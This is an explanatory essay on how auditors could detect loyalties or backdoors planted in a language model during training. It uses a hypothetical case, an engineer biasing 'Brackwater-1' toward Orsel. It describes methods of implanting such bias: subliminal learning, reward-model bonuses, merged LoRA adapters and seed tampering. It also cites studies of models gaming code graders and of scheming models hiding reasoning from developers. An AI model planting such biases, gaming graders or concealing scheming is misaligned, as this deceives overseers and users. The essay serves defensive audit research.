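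The effect also occurs with political preferences. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, gave a Qwen teacher a preference for Donald Trump and trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about preferences, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. In a similar experiment with a preference for pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

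A secret loyalty is more complicated than a favourite politician because it has to stay hidden until the right situation arises. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested a conditional behaviour. A teacher model answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name, and a student model learned from the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. To get this result, the researchers trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not only on the tokens it chose. They mention secret loyalties as a reason for the research but did not test one.

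Researchers disagree about how much this matters for ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training with LoRA, a common kind of adapter, and disappears when a developer trains all the weights. They also found the effect fragile. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

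Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the first part. They trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favourite animal in 87% of answers, while a student whose weights were all trainable did so in only 3%. With far more data, however, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Adapters therefore make the effect much easier to produce but aren't necessary for it, and a developer with a very large set of model-written text can't assume that training all the weights will prevent it.

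The teacher usually has to be closely related to the student, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports some transfer between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data and sizes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds the signal weaker across models. The need for a close relationship would stop some outsiders, but Brackwater's engineer could use a copy of the company's own base model as the teacher. An auditor with the corpus would then see only the numbers, but she would need to test the model that generated them.

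Feng and colleagues also studied two less exotic methods. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. Later work found that people and AI judges can often still identify the preference by reading the data. In logit-linear selection, someone takes an existing dataset of human or AI preferences between answers and keeps the examples that best fit the desired bias. Every example kept could be genuine, so the clearest evidence of manipulation would be the code that selected them.

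The experiments show that finding nothing suspicious in the training data doesn't rule out a simple bias or a partial backdoor, though nobody has yet shown that a full secret loyalty can spread through data that look innocent.

### Backdoors that no test can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what an auditor can learn from weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The first is that an attacker can add a backdoor based on a digital signature to any classifier, and someone who can only query the altered classifier can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original.

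The second result applies to auditors who have the complete network and its training data. For certain simple networks, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker uses honest data and the normal training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network.

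Language models don't fit the second result's assumptions well. The result covers networks whose inner weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the final layer, whereas developers train a language model's weights throughout the network. The attacker also activates the backdoor by making a small, secret change to an input, but a broad loyalty has to work without such a change. So the result doesn't show that loyalties in language models are undetectable. It does rule out an efficient test guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network, and it describes a case where the data are clean and the tampering happened elsewhere in training.

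### Would better white-box tests be enough?

Whichever method Brackwater's engineer used, the loyalty ended up in the weights. If auditors could read weights well enough to find it, they wouldn't need the reward model, the adapter or the edit log, and Brackwater could keep its trade secrets. The European Commission can already demand access to weights, so this approach might not need a new law.

Some evidence supports this view. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which simple measurements of internal activity detected backdoored models, and they suggest that white-box methods might succeed where their own black-box tests failed. Team 1 solved Anthropic's game in 90 minutes by looking inside the model. White-box tests might also catch some subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that traits tend to transfer if researchers can produce them by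 pushing a model's internal activity in a single direction, which would give an auditor something fairly simple to look for. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a single direction only partly reproduced the skills their students had learned.

But white-box tests are not currently good enough to rely on. In AuditBench they did worse than the best black-box tools, and the models tested may be easier to audit than real ones because each had a single behaviour trained into it. Team 1's method also depended on training data, because researchers work out what a sparse autoencoder's feature means by reading the training passages that activate it most. The weights would have been much less useful without that data.

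Even a very good white-box test might show that Brackwater-1 favours Orsel, but it would not show whether an engineer, an outside hacker or a badly designed reward caused this. Brackwater would need to know the cause to fix the problem, and a regulator would need to know it to decide whom to hold responsible.

If white-box tests improve a lot, lawmakers should ask for fewer artifacts, and they could write a review date into a mandate for that purpose. But letting developers discard their records now in the hope of better tests would be risky, because an auditor in 2028 may need records from models in training today.

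## What would training code, reward models and RL environments add?

Brackwater's reward model, RL environments and training code determine which answers training reinforces in the model. An auditor who had them could check whether any part of the process rewarded the model for favouring Orsel, without first having to get the finished model to show that bias.

### How a small bonus changes a model

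In reinforcement learning, a developer usually wants higher scores without letting the model drift too far from the version it started with, the reference model. The standard method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, multiplied by a constant β. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and r(x,y) is the reward, training tries to maximise

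$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the maximum, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and divide by a constant Z(x) so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* assign the same probabilities, so the best possible model is π\*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same result, although its β is the inverse of this one.

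Suppose Brackwater's engineer gives a bonus b to every answer that favours Orsel. The probability of each of those answers gains a factor of exp(b/β), and Z(x) is the same for all answers to a question. The bonus therefore multiplies the odds that the model favours Orsel by exp(b/β), whatever else the reward model prefers. If b is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the model would otherwise have favoured Orsel in 1% of its answers, the bonus raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, so the model favours Orsel in about 60% of its answers.

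| Bonus | β | Odds multiplied by | Answers favouring Orsel (1% without the bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |

The effect of a 0.5 bonus can be dramatic or easy to overlook, depending on β. Brackwater's corpus contains neither number. An auditor might find the bonus in the reward model, but would also need β, which is set in the training code or its configuration files, to know how much the bonus mattered.

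Real training only approximates the formula, though Shapira and colleagues note that common algorithms should come close if they run long enough on a sufficiently flexible model. Under the formula, a bonus amplifies habits the model already has. If the model would otherwise favour Orsel in one answer in a million, the same bonus would raise that only to about one in 6,700. A reward model is therefore unlikely to be the only source of an elaborate loyalty, and an auditor who finds a bonus should also look at the demonstrations.

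### Testing a reward model with paired answers

An auditor with the corpus might notice if someone had falsified the human comparisons used to train a reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback can strengthen a bias in such comparisons. But if an engineer altered the reward model after Brackwater had trained it on honest comparisons, the auditor would need the reward model itself to detect the change.

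Even without tampering, the comparisons don't fully determine how a reward model scores responses. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's values, which someone reading the comparisons couldn't see. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was surprisingly durable.

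The most direct test for a loyalty is to score matched pairs of answers. The auditor writes a question, such as which fund a pensioner should choose, and two answers that differ only in whom they favour. She has the reward model score both, repeats this for many questions, and averages the differences in score. Dividing the average by β gives a rough estimate of how strongly training pushed the model towards Orsel. She only needs to send text to the reward model and read the scores, so Brackwater could allow the test without handing over the weights.

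Researchers already use versions of this test for other biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models rewrite an answer to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. They used rewriting models from three companies so that one model's tendencies wouldn't distort the result. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) keeps the answer identical and changes the user described in the prompt. A recent open reward model scored the same answers higher when that user was white or male. An auditor of Brackwater could use the second version to check whether the reward model scores answers differently for users who work for Orsel.

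Some evidence suggests that these scores predict what a model learns. For questions in which the user stated a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model scored agreeing answers higher, and less likely on the others.

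An average can hide a loyalty, however. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the result when training optimises strongly for reward. Suppose one in 100 of the answers favouring Orsel gets a bonus of 1.0. The average difference is then 0.01, which an auditor would probably dismiss as noise, but at a β of 0.1 the formula still raises the share of answers favouring Orsel from 1% to about 69%. Actual training might never find the answers with the bonus, since at first the model would give one only about once in 10,000 attempts. But an auditor should look at the highest scores as well as the average.

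Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, a difference hidden by their overall scores. A reward model that favoured Orsel in investment advice but marked it down elsewhere could look neutral, so the auditor should report results for each kind of question separately.

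She also needs to compare the scores with those from other companies' reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases about length, flattery, overconfidence and the writing style of particular models. Ordinary reward models probably also prefer some company names to others without anyone intending it. In *Alignment Tampering*, reward models trained on biased comparisons preferred the answers containing a favoured keyword in 63% to 97% of pairs, while outside reward models did so in 13% to 30%. If only Brackwater's reward model preferred Orsel, that would be much more suspicious than if every reward model did. A reward model without that preference wouldn't clear Brackwater-1 completely, because *Alignment Tampering* also found that unbiased reward models can strengthen a bias if the biased answers happen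 to be better written or more useful.

None of these studies tests a reward model for loyalty to a particular company, state or person. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) comes fairly close, as it examines whose opinions seven open reward models reward. The models ranked demographic groups in a similar order and best matched people from the American South with less formal education. But those are large groups, and nobody had tried to hide the preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is closer in subject. To check their measurement, the researchers instructed models to favour a single authority, in one case OpenAI's leadership. But they tested language models rather than reward models, and the preference came from a prompt, not from training.

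### Searching without a suspect

The matching test is much weaker if the auditor doesn't know the principal. With 200 plausible principals and 50 kinds of situation, she has 10,000 combinations to check. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 500 would look suspicious by chance. She could require stronger evidence for each combination, as Wang and colleagues did for the candidate biases they tested, but she would then be more likely to miss a small bonus.

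This search is still more practical on a reward model than on a finished model. A finished model has to produce the loyal answer before an auditor can see it, and it may have learned to hide its loyalty. A reward model scores any answer it is given, so the auditor can write the loyal answer herself. Scoring also takes much less computing power than holding thousands of conversations.

Other methods search for biases without a preset list. Wang and colleagues had a language model read sampled answers with their scores, guess which features raised the scores, test the guesses on matched pairs, and refine the best ones. In a leading open reward model, they found 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of those biases held up on new questions. On questions about politics, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a bias that a preset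 list would probably miss. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly proposes features that might explain a reward model's choices and tests each by adding or removing it.

Both methods would probably miss a loyalty to Orsel. Wang and colleagues' search can suggest only features that appear in some of the sampled answers, and few ordinary answers mention any given investor. Both methods also discard preferences that seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues keep a feature only if a second AI model rates it unfavourably, and *RewardExplainer* keeps one only if the reward model's scores conflict with human judgement. The second model and human judges might both rate an answer that recommends a respectable Orsel fund as acceptable. To detect such a loyalty, an auditor would have to drop these filters and accept many more false alarms.

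Christian and colleagues avoid sampling by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer. This could reveal an unexpected name among the highest-scoring tokens, provided the name fits in one token and the loyalty shows up in one-word answers. They also describe how to reverse the formula to infer the reward from the model before and after reinforcement learning. The change in each answer's log probability, multiplied by β, gives the implied reward, up to a constant. To choose the best version of this measure, they made a Gemma model favour ten words related to authority and checked which version recovered them most reliably. An auditor could use the measure if Brackwater had lost its reward model, provided it had kept the earlier checkpoint.

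Finding a bias in a reward model wouldn't prove that the language model shares it. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model might never learn such a bias, because the answers that would earn the extra reward may be too unlike anything it writes. A reward model's preference for Orsel also wouldn't show that anyone intended it, since accidental biases are so common.

### What a reviewer would look for in an RL environment

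An environment's grader may be either a program that runs tests or another AI model that follows written instructions. A reviewer could check Brackwater's 40 graders for rules that have nothing to do with the task, such as extra credit for using a particular supplier. This would catch a careless engineer, but missing checks are harder to notice.

Missing checks are common in coding environments. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models write patches that would pass a task's tests without properly fixing the fault, then ran each patch and compared its behaviour with that of the known correct fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. An audit may therefore find no gaps only because the attacker was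 weak.

These gaps affected real training data. Rajan checked 873 successful attempts from the set used to fine-tune an open coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation the task described. AI reviewers judged many of those differences harmless, but the main review classed 6.9% of the attempts as wrong fixes that had passed the tests. One removed security checks from code that issues access credentials. These gaps look accidental, but a grader that doesn't check security could also train a coding model to leave openings for a principal, without the grader's code mentioning that principal.

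Rajan's method doesn't apply directly to loyalties because it needs a correct answer to compare against, and there usually isn't one for how favourably to describe an investor. A reviewer could instead adapt the matching test by swapping Orsel's name for a competitor's throughout a recorded attempt and checking whether the grader gives the same score. As with reward models, she would need some idea of which names to try.

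The reviewer should also be independent of the environment's author. The *K2-Horizon* team found that when the reference solution and the grader derived an answer in the same way, they could share a mistake, so the solution passed and every correct answer failed. The team now checks the expected answer separately before trusting a task that no agent can solve. An engineer who wrote both a biased task and its grader could likewise make them agree. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used a separately written checker to audit 720 tasks in 120 simulated web environments. It found that fixed rules raised few false alarms but missed many faults, while a single review by a language model caught more faults but also changed things that weren't broken.

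Even if every grader is fair, the choice of tasks can be biased. Suppose Brackwater trains its model to select financial products, and an Orsel product is the best choice in most of the tasks. Each grader correctly rewards the best choice, but the model may learn to pick Orsel by default. To detect this, a reviewer would have to check who benefits from the right answers across all 40 environments and how often training used each task. She couldn't do this with only a sample that Brackwater had chosen.

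Developers also filter rollouts, for example to remove attempts in which a tool crashed. Suppose a model succeeds 100 times, half with Orsel's product and half with a competitor's, and a filter removes 40 of the competitor's successes. Orsel's product then accounts for 83% of the remaining successes, though all of them are genuine. The reviewer could detect this skew only with the filtering rule or the discarded rollouts.

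At least one developer already reviews its environments on a large scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 147 environments every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts. The team looked for models trying to read the grader's files and for large clusters of identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer earned points. They also reconstructed what the model had made in the three best attempts in each environment and checked what it did. Auditors testing for loyalty could use the same records to check which companies or people the highest-scoring attempts favoured, but none of these environment studies did so.

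### Are rollouts training data?

It is unclear whether California's AB 2013 covers rollouts, partly because a developer can delete a rollout as soon as training has used it. The law requires a developer to disclose who owns its datasets and when it collected them, and those requirements hardly fit text that may exist only while training runs.

The best argument for counting rollouts as training data is that the model learns from them just as it learns from demonstrations. Developers sometimes turn rollouts into demonstrations. The attempts Rajan examined began as an AI agent's work on coding tasks. Someone kept the ones that passed the tests and fine-tuned a model on them, and by then they were a stored dataset. It would be odd to count the same text as training data if a developer saved it for a week before using it, but not if the developer used it immediately.

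The argument against disclosing rollouts is mostly practical. If *Avalon-M1*'s figures are typical, a month of training could produce from 100,000 to 3 million rollouts, some of them long. Readers would learn almost nothing from a one-paragraph public summary of them. A developer could also fairly argue that rollouts are a product of training and that the prompts are the data.

Developers could avoid a duty limited to stored data by deleting rollouts sooner, so it would be better for a law to name rollouts separately and require developers to keep a random sample, including discarded attempts. A sample of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a behaviour that occurred once in 1,000 attempts, but would have only about a 10% chance of including one that occurred once in 100,000. Developers could also save every attempt that mentioned a company or public figure, though that wouldn't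 help if the model favoured a principal without naming them.

Rollouts are also hard to interpret alone. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a reader needs to know the training objective, how the developer filters bad attempts, and settings such as the group size (the number of times the model attempts each task). In many systems, training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. An attempt that scores 0.8 becomes more likely if the average is 0.5 and less likely if it is 0.9. A reviewer with only the rollout and its score couldn't tell whether training had made that attempt more or less likely.

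### What training code would show

The central part of the training code is the loss function, which calculates how wrong the model's output is so that each training step can reduce the error. An engineer could add a term to the loss that pushes the model toward a particular behavior, and that term would not appear in any dataset.

The code also determines how much each example counts and in what order the model sees the examples, which an auditor couldn't learn from a copy of the corpus. Suppose 100 of Brackwater's 100,000 demonstrations favour Orsel. They are 0.1% of the data, and an auditor might reasonably think that too few to matter. But if the code gives each of them 50 times the normal weight, they supply almost 5% of the total weight. The code can also save them for the end of training, so that later examples are less likely to weaken their effect.

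Before training begins, the code sets the initial weights, usually at random, and defines the model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, in certain simple networks, someone could plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering with the initial random numbers. If a developer records the random seed, a reviewer can regenerate those numbers and check that they came from the usual generator, but would also have to ask who chose the seed. A reviewer could spot an unusual connection in the architecture by reading the training code, or by examining the finished model and the code that runs it.

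Researchers have paid less attention to this route than to data. Banerjee and Aarne exclude bugs in training infrastructure from their report, though they consider it quite plausible that attackers would use such bugs to slow a rival's AI development. None of the recent studies discussed here tests whether reviewers can find a loyalty in training code.

Code is at least easier to read than model weights, because programmers write it for other programmers to maintain. A reviewer of Brackwater's 14 repositories could start with the few files that calculate the loss, load the data and combine the rewards. She could also search for the names of companies and people. The history of changes is often more useful than the code, because it shows who added an unexplained reward weight and whether anyone approved it. *Development-time threats*, from the security organisation OWASP, recommends keeping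 reward functions under version control, restricting access to them, and having different people write, review and deploy changes. If Brackwater followed that advice, its engineer would need a colleague to approve his reward bonus, or would have to get around the rule.

Reading the code has clear limits. Much of what matters is in configuration files, which may hold β and the weight of each dataset, and the same code can produce very different models with different settings. A harmful line may also look like an ordinary mistake, such as a mask that leaves certain examples out of the penalty for drifting. Rajan's results suggest caution, although they concern tests for coding tasks. He asked an AI judge to decide, without running anything, whether a new test would block a particular bad patch. He could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test would work by running the code, and 30 of them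 were wrong.

So a reviewer should be able to run the code as well as read it. She could train a small model on two datasets that were identical except that one named Orsel wherever the other named a competitor, and check whether the code gave the examples the same weight and loss. She wouldn't need to repeat Brackwater's whole training run. Rajan spent less than $15 on AI services to check his 49 coding tasks by running them, though preparing a company's private training code to run elsewhere would surely cost far more. She can still learn from reading the code which settings, files and people to ask about, but reading alone isn't enough to conclude that the code is clean.

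## What would checkpoints, adapters and edit logs add?

Training code and reward models show how a developer intended to change a model. Intermediate checkpoints, adapters and edit logs record how its weights actually changed, including changes made outside the developer's own training runs.

### Changes that need no training text

Anyone with write access to a model's weight files can change the model without using any training data, and developers do this for ordinary reasons. *BrainSurgery* (2026) presents a tool that makes such changes from written instructions, so others can repeat them exactly.

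If Brackwater's engineer merges his own adapter into the model, the company's data, reward model and RL environments don't change. The finished model contains the edit, but an auditor can't tell from one set of weights which parts are recent. To detect the edit, the auditor needs either an accurate entry in the edit log or two successive checkpoints to compare.

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is with a short script. *BrainSurgery* includes one that lists every block that is missing from one checkpoint or has different values in the two. The list is not much use after normal training, because nearly every block will differ, but it is a strong test when nothing should have changed. If Brackwater's log has no entries between the last checkpoint and the release, the two files should be identical, and an auditor can confirm this without knowing what any of the weights do.

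If Brackwater kept the earlier checkpoint, the adapter and the merge settings, she can also check a recorded merge by repeating it and seeing whether she gets exactly the same weights. Repeating weeks of training would be far more expensive, and small hardware differences could produce slightly different weights even if everyone were honest.

### What a merged adapter leaves behind

LoRA adapters leave a weight matrix W as it is and learn two thin matrices, B and A. Merging adds their product to the original:

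$$W' = W + BA.$$

Suppose the weight matrix W is 8,192 × 8,192, so it has 67,108,864 parameters. In a rank-16 adapter, matrix B is 8,192 × 16 and matrix A is 16 × 8,192. Together they have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters, or 0.39% as many as W.

After the merge, the matrix is the same size as before, and the engineer can delete the adapter file. But if the auditor has both checkpoints, she can subtract W from W′ to recover BA. Every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, so the difference has rank 16, which means 16 independent directions are enough to build it. Ordinary training of all the weights would usually produce a difference with a much higher rank, so a rank of 16 is good evidence that someone merged an adapter, even if the engineer has deleted the file.

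The auditor can use this to test the edit log. Suppose the log records only two changes between two saved checkpoints, both merges of rank-16 adapters. Together, the merges can produce a difference of rank 32 at most, so if the difference between the checkpoints has rank 48, the log is incomplete. In practice, developers store weights as rounded numbers, which adds faint noise to the difference, so she would look for a few strong directions above the noise rather than an exact count.

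This only works if Brackwater kept both checkpoints and nothing else changed in between. If the engineer merged his adapter halfway through a month of reinforcement learning, and the nearest checkpoints are from the start and end of that month, the difference will also include a month of legitimate changes. The adapter might still stand out if it had a large effect on the weights, but it might not, so a record-keeping duty should require a copy immediately before and after every merge or direct edit, as well as at regular intervals. Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If Brackwater-1 had 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint would take up 140 gigabytes and all 70 checkpoints about 10 terabytes.

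Finding a merged adapter doesn't show what it does, and most adapters are innocent. For that, the auditor has to interpret the difference.

### Reading the difference between two checkpoints

Model diffing compares a model before and after further training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several diffing methods on the same set of models. The researchers trained backdoors into copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. One copy brought up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. Another took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him, which is roughly the reverse of a loyalty. They then compared each copy with the original, using methods that need neither the trigger nor the training data.

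Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the strongest directions in the difference, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten. That is much better than the results of black-box tests on finished models, but the comparison is loose because those tests looked for different behaviours and success here didn't require anyone to work out what the model was doing.

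The score also overstates the method's usefulness, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on knowing the target word in advance. An auditor would have 16 lists of words for every layer of the model and would have to notice which entry mattered. A model would probably also split an unusual name like Orsel into several tokens, so the name might not appear in any list.

When the researchers trained the backdoored models to behave like the original on ordinary prompts, comparisons of outputs and internal activity mostly failed, but the best weight comparison still worked. When they rearranged the weights without changing the model's behaviour, the weight comparison failed and the other two worked. No single method withstood both, so an auditor should use several. Rearranging the weights also makes two checkpoints look very different in every direction, and an auditor with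 an edit log could ask why.

False alarms are a problem too. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. When they checked the controls, they found that two apparent detections were false. Brackwater might have fine-tuned its model on Orsel's public filings for a legitimate reason, and a comparison could then turn up Orsel-related words even if the model had no loyalty to Orsel.

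Some methods don't require access to the weights. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, gave two versions of a model the same ordinary web text and counted which words the later version was more likely to use. On models with planted biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of the biases, without the researchers having to guess them. The method needs only each model's scores for possible next tokens, so Brackwater could run both checkpoints on its own machines and send the auditor the scores. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs works about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

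An auditor will usually do better if the checkpoints are close together. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic affects a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, which makes the topic easy to identify. But Kocher and colleagues report that this signal weakens when the training also includes unrelated data. Their own method held up better in tests with up to two parts unrelated data to one part narrow data. Comparing Brackwater's base model with its release would show the combined effect of all the company's later training, while comparing successive checkpoints would break that training into smaller pieces.

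Tools that look for internal features unique to one of two models need particular care. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports few false positives for a recent version, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that part of an apparent difference can come from how researchers train the tool. In a toy model with known features, one such difference disappeared when the tool had more capacity and fewer features to learn.

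### What outsiders have found in open models

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if a developer releases the checkpoints. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) studied advice that loses sight of what the user wants. It could not identify which training stage was responsible in closed models, because their developers don't release checkpoints from each stage, so it used open models, including three successive versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI.

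The best example of a discovery comes from the same model. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2 before and after preference training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They sampled several hundred user prompts and training pairs, and grouped the changes in behaviour that resembled the effect of particular pairs. In one alarming group, the earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the later one complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The later checkpoint still refused the same requests without the addition.

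Nobody had planted this behaviour, and standard safety tests missed it because they don't usually add formatting instructions to harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the training pairs by how strongly they pushed the model towards the behaviour, for about $30 in computing. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the harmful answer was wrongly marked as preferred. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating the preference training cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut them by 78%.

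The cause was in the data, which was already public, but the researchers learned what to look for by comparing the two checkpoints. A right to the corpus alone might therefore not have been enough. Comparing checkpoints might help in a different way at Brackwater. If the model started to favour Orsel between two checkpoints and none of the data used in that interval appeared to push it in that direction, the auditor would have a good reason to ask about unrecorded changes. This would be a lead rather than proof, because the ranking method might have failed.

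Other comparisons show that training doesn't improve a model's behaviour steadily. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that an AI judge classified as unsafe. "Instruct" is the ordinary version of the model, and "Think" is the one that reasons at length before it answers.

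| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, the final Instruct model was less safe than a version from earlier in its training by a factor of two. Preference training made both versions less safe, and later reinforcement learning only partly reversed this for Instruct. An outsider with only the finished model could measure its 9.8% result, but wouldn't know that the developer once had a safer version or which training stage made the model less safe.

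Two checkpoints with the same test score can also respond very differently to further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the same kinds of further training to two OLMo 2 checkpoints that had both scored 3.5% on a set of mathematics problems. The best result from the earlier checkpoint was 8.5%, and the best from the later one was 55.0%. A checkpoint that passes every loyalty test might likewise be much easier to make loyal than the one before it.

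Researchers will have more of this material. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* put the largest K2-Horizon model at 375 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest Olmo 3. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute (Ai2) released five small models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, usually saved every 1,000 training steps. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says researchers can use them to see when a capability emerges, or restart training from any saved point. These are base models, so they can't show how later training changes a model's loyalties. But auditors could practise on them. For example, a colleague could plant a harmless preference after a randomly chosen checkpoint, and the auditors could try to identify that checkpoint.

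### Apollo's proposal to assess the whole training run

In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that third parties routinely examine how developers train frontier models after pretraining, instead of testing only the finished model. It calls this a training-run assessment. Apollo is worried about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers.

In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints for signs of scheming, such as seeking power or behaving well only to avoid being retrained. In the simpler version, the developer runs a fixed set of tests supplied by the evaluator and returns the rollouts. In the more useful version, the evaluator queries the checkpoints directly and can follow up on anything odd. Both versions require the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but no training data or code.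 Apollo thinks developers could start on the simpler version immediately.

A data inspection covers what the model learned from. The evaluator might begin with demonstrations, go on to RL environments and reward models, and eventually read rollouts together with their scores. It would go this far because scheming during training, where the model may have received a reward for it, is more worrying than scheming in an artificial test. Apollo suggests several ways to start small. The developer could share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or let the evaluator practise on an old training run. The developer could also run the evaluator's grading instructions on its own data and return only the scores.

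For a process review, the developer records each time it intervened in training, what it had noticed, and what it did, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint, adding demonstrations or repairing an environment. Apollo expects companies to find this record easier to share than their data.

Apollo gives several reasons for using outsiders. Developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem customers would never notice, and other people have little reason to trust a developer that says it found nothing. Specialists could also work for several companies. The work can go on during training, so it need not delay a release.

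The case for examining earlier checkpoints is that scheming may be easier to detect in them than in the final model. Apollo expects a model to be bad at scheming at first. It would probably have to reason about gaming its training in its chain of thought, and it would misbehave where its developers could see. Further training would then remove this evidence. Penalising visible misbehaviour would teach the model to misbehave only when it was unlikely to be caught. Pressure to keep reasoning short would encourage it to stop writing down familiar steps, and training it to sound helpful and harmless would make the remaining reasoning look more innocent. Apollo estimates a somewhat more than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end.

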